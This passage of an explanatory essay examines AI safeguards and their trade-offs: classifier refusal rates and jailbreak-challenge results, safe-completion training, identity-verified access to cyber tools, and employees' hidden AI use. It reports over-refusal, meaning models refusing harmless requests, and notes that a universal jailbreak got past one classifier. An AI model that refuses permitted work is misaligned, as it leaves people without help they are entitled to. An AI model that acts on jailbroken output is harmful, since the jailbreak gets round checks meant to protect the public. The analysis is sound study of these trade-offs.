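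| 2026 version | 0.05% | about 1% | One serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts |

Sharma and colleagues reduced the refusal rate from 44 to 1.74 percent without dropping any topics. They described harmless content in more detail, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. The prototype had been far from the Pareto frontier, since a better design could provide the same protection without most of its refusals of harmless requests.

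The 0.38-percentage-point increase amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, too few to rule out chance. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) then reduced the computing needed by using a two-step check, much like the one in Claude Code's automatic reviewer. The first step, which takes very little computing, reads signals inside the main model as it answers and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a stronger classifier. The system ultimately refuses about one in 110 of those.

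Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, about a third lower than the 0.073 percent it gives for the earlier type of classifier. The paper also describes the new rate as an 87 percent drop from 0.38 percent, but that is not a like-for-like comparison. The large gain was in efficiency, as the new version needs only 3.5 percent of the extra computing that the old one did. An intermediate version refused less often, at 0.036 percent, but cost eight times as much to run as the final one. Anthropic thus accepted about 14 more refusals per 100,000 queries to save money.

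Cunningham and colleagues also report that the final version was the hardest to break. At the earlier type's rate of 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts, one would expect 3.7 flaws in 198,000. Finding one or none by luck would have a probability of:

e^−3.7 × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12 percent

So the new version was probably no weaker, but the evidence that it was stronger is thin.

If one query in 2,000 came from a researcher working on dangerous chemicals for a good reason, a safeguard that refused all of those queries and no others would have an overall refusal rate of 0.05 percent.

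The classifiers also don't have to be unbreakable to be useful. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of the system. It held for five days, and then four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says it hopes the few attacks that get through will take far more effort to find. That is a reasonable aim against an amateur, but less reassuring against a well-funded group that needs to succeed only once.

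### Answering part of the question

A worried car owner and a thief might both ask how thieves steal cars. A model trained to refuse harmful requests answers fully or not at all, depending on which of them seems to be asking. Small differences in wording can change the result. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 model answered one request in detail and refused another for exactly the same information.

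OpenAI trained models to consider whether an answer would be dangerous regardless of who received it. The model can answer fully, give general information without usable instructions, or decline and suggest something safer. OpenAI's revised policy allows it to give a broad overview of well-known methods of car theft, but it should still refuse if the user announces a plan to cause harm.

During training, each answer to a safety-related prompt earns a reward:

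reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores each run from 0 to 1 and are multiplied together. With invented scores, a manual for stealing cars might get 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and an overview with advice on protecting a car 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it can without becoming unsafe, whereas the older training rewarded it for refusing the right prompts.

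Yuan and colleagues compared a refusal-trained model with a new model that differed only in its safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 percent of the new model's answers safe and 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers found the new model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent.

OpenAI's automatic grading showed an even larger gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts, but some of that gain comes from how the responses were scored. The scale runs from 1 to 4, with 1 for a bare refusal and 2 for safety education, so a model gains a point just by explaining why it won't help. The human comparison is better evidence, although OpenAI also ran it.

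Partial answers may also make mistakes less serious. Graders judged 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers to biology prompts to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. These two models differ in many other ways, but the matched pair showed the same tendency across the wider set of prompts.

A partial answer can leave a professional without the detail they need, and they may not realise that anything is missing. Weidener and colleagues point out that in automated research, a refusal at any step stops the whole process. A partial answer could let the process continue with a gap, which may be worse. Nine of the 18 leading models in their study often gave hedged, incomplete help with the toxin prompts, and a simple count of refusals leaves out these answers.

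### Checking who is asking

In cybersecurity, even a very good classifier may not be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because the requests can be identical. A defender may want working code that exploits a flaw, to prove that the flaw is real or check that a repair has fixed it, while an attacker wants the same code to break in. The alternative is to check the person making the request.

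OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". In April 2026 OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, while Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that ordinary users of GPT-6 Astra can have it review code for security problems and repair them, but it refuses to write an exploit even as a demonstration. A small group of testers got fuller access first, with more people to follow through OpenAI's Daybreak programme.

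Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99,000 defenders and 1,000 attackers want help with exploits. Suppose also that verification lets in 60 percent of the defenders and 2 percent of the attackers.

| Policy | Defenders helped | Defenders turned away | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 99,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 99,000 | 0 |
| Answer verified people | 59,400 | 39,600 | 20 |

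Verification is a large improvement on both blanket policies, but it still leaves 39,600 defenders without help, because some won't apply and others will fail the checks.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must show a government ID and pass the kind of identity checks that banks use. Since 1 September 2026 they must also sign in with a passkey stored on a hardware device, or their account goes back to standard access. The passkey rule makes sense because a thief who took over a verified account would gain its privileges, but it also requires a device that people can lose.

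Applicants may also have to describe their organisation and the defensive work they want to do. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warns that "Approval is not automatic." Any review causes delay, which matters most to someone who has just discovered a break-in and has never applied. OpenAI also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which probably favours established companies over students, hobbyists and volunteers who maintain charity websites. Researchers who work under a pseudonym must give OpenAI their real identity to get access.

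Approved users also have to turn on "reduced refusals" with a switch in the Codex app, according to OpenAI. The stricter default is sensible, but people who forget the switch will get refusals they didn't expect. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* covers unexpected safety messages as well as identity checks and security keys.

### Where refused users go

A biologist whose model refuses a harmless request might switch to another model. If that model has weaker safeguards, the refusal has made nobody safer, and the company behind the first model has lost the chance to spot misuse. People often use this argument against strict refusals, and it resembles what happened with passwords and sandboxes.

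No good study appears to have shown that refusals drive many users to other AI models. *RefusalBench* shows that users could find a more permissive model, since the 19 it tested differed enormously in how often they refused the same prompts, and three refused hardly any of the openly harmful ones. But it didn't test how people respond to a refusal. They might instead rephrase the question, look in a textbook, apply for trusted access or give up.

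A company could partly test whether refusals drive users to other models by randomly giving some users a slightly stricter refusal threshold and checking how many came back the next month. It would not see where the others went, so researchers would also need volunteers who let them record which models they use. They would also need to check whether attackers switch. If attackers switch more readily than harmless users, even a very accurate refusal protects the public only to the extent that the refusing model is better than its rivals.

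### Employees who hide their use of AI

Employers that ban AI tools usually worry about leaks, not attacks by their own staff. As in the older field studies, the employees are trying to get work done. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Samsung banned such tools in 2023 after employees uploaded confidential source code to a public chatbot. "Shadow AI" is a common name for AI tools that an employer has not approved.

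The best survey evidence comes from University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). Two Melbourne academics led the study, which questioned 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, as TechInformed reports. It is more independent than surveys by companies that sell AI tools, but not entirely so, because KPMG is a consultancy with an interest in how companies manage AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives the main results:

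- 58 percent of employees regularly used AI at work.
- 70 percent used free public tools, and 42 percent used tools their employer provided.
- 44 percent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules.
- 61 percent had avoided revealing that they used it.

If the 70 and 42 percent are shares of the same group, at least 12 percent used both kinds of tool. Providing an approved tool therefore does not always stop people from using others.

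These figures don't show that bans cause hidden use. Someone who doesn't mention that a chatbot drafted an email counts as hiding it, even if the employer would not have minded. People may also keep quiet because they fear looking lazy or easy to replace. KPMG's *Trust in AI 2025* (2025) reports that half of the US workforce said they used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. An explicit ban is unlikely to explain this use, since these people didn't know whether there was one. KPMG nevertheless concludes that people without access to AI will find their own way to it, although the uploads at Samsung came before the ban.

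*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and partially sighted software professionals, some of whom secretly used AI at companies that prohibited it. Three used it on their own laptops, not on company devices. One described having to choose between hiding it and working more slowly than colleagues. Another, who sometimes supervised other employees, ignored hidden use that seemed responsible. This resembles the shadow security that Kirlappos and colleagues found, where staff replaced an official rule with their own idea of a safe one. For these workers, a ban can also remove a tool that compensates for software designed for sighted people.

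The interviews show that bans do not stop everyone from using AI and that they lead some people to hide their use. They can't show whether bans reduce overall use or prevent leaks. If a company has 580 AI users and 2 percent of them leak something sensitive in a year, it has about 12 leaks. A ban might cut the number of users to 300, but those people would be working in secret with whatever tools they could find. There would then be more leaks than before if 5 percent of them leaked something (15 leaks), and fewer if 3 percent did (nine). A large employer could find out which happens by introducing a ban in some randomly chosen departments before others and comparing leaks, using a measure that doesn't rely on people to confess.
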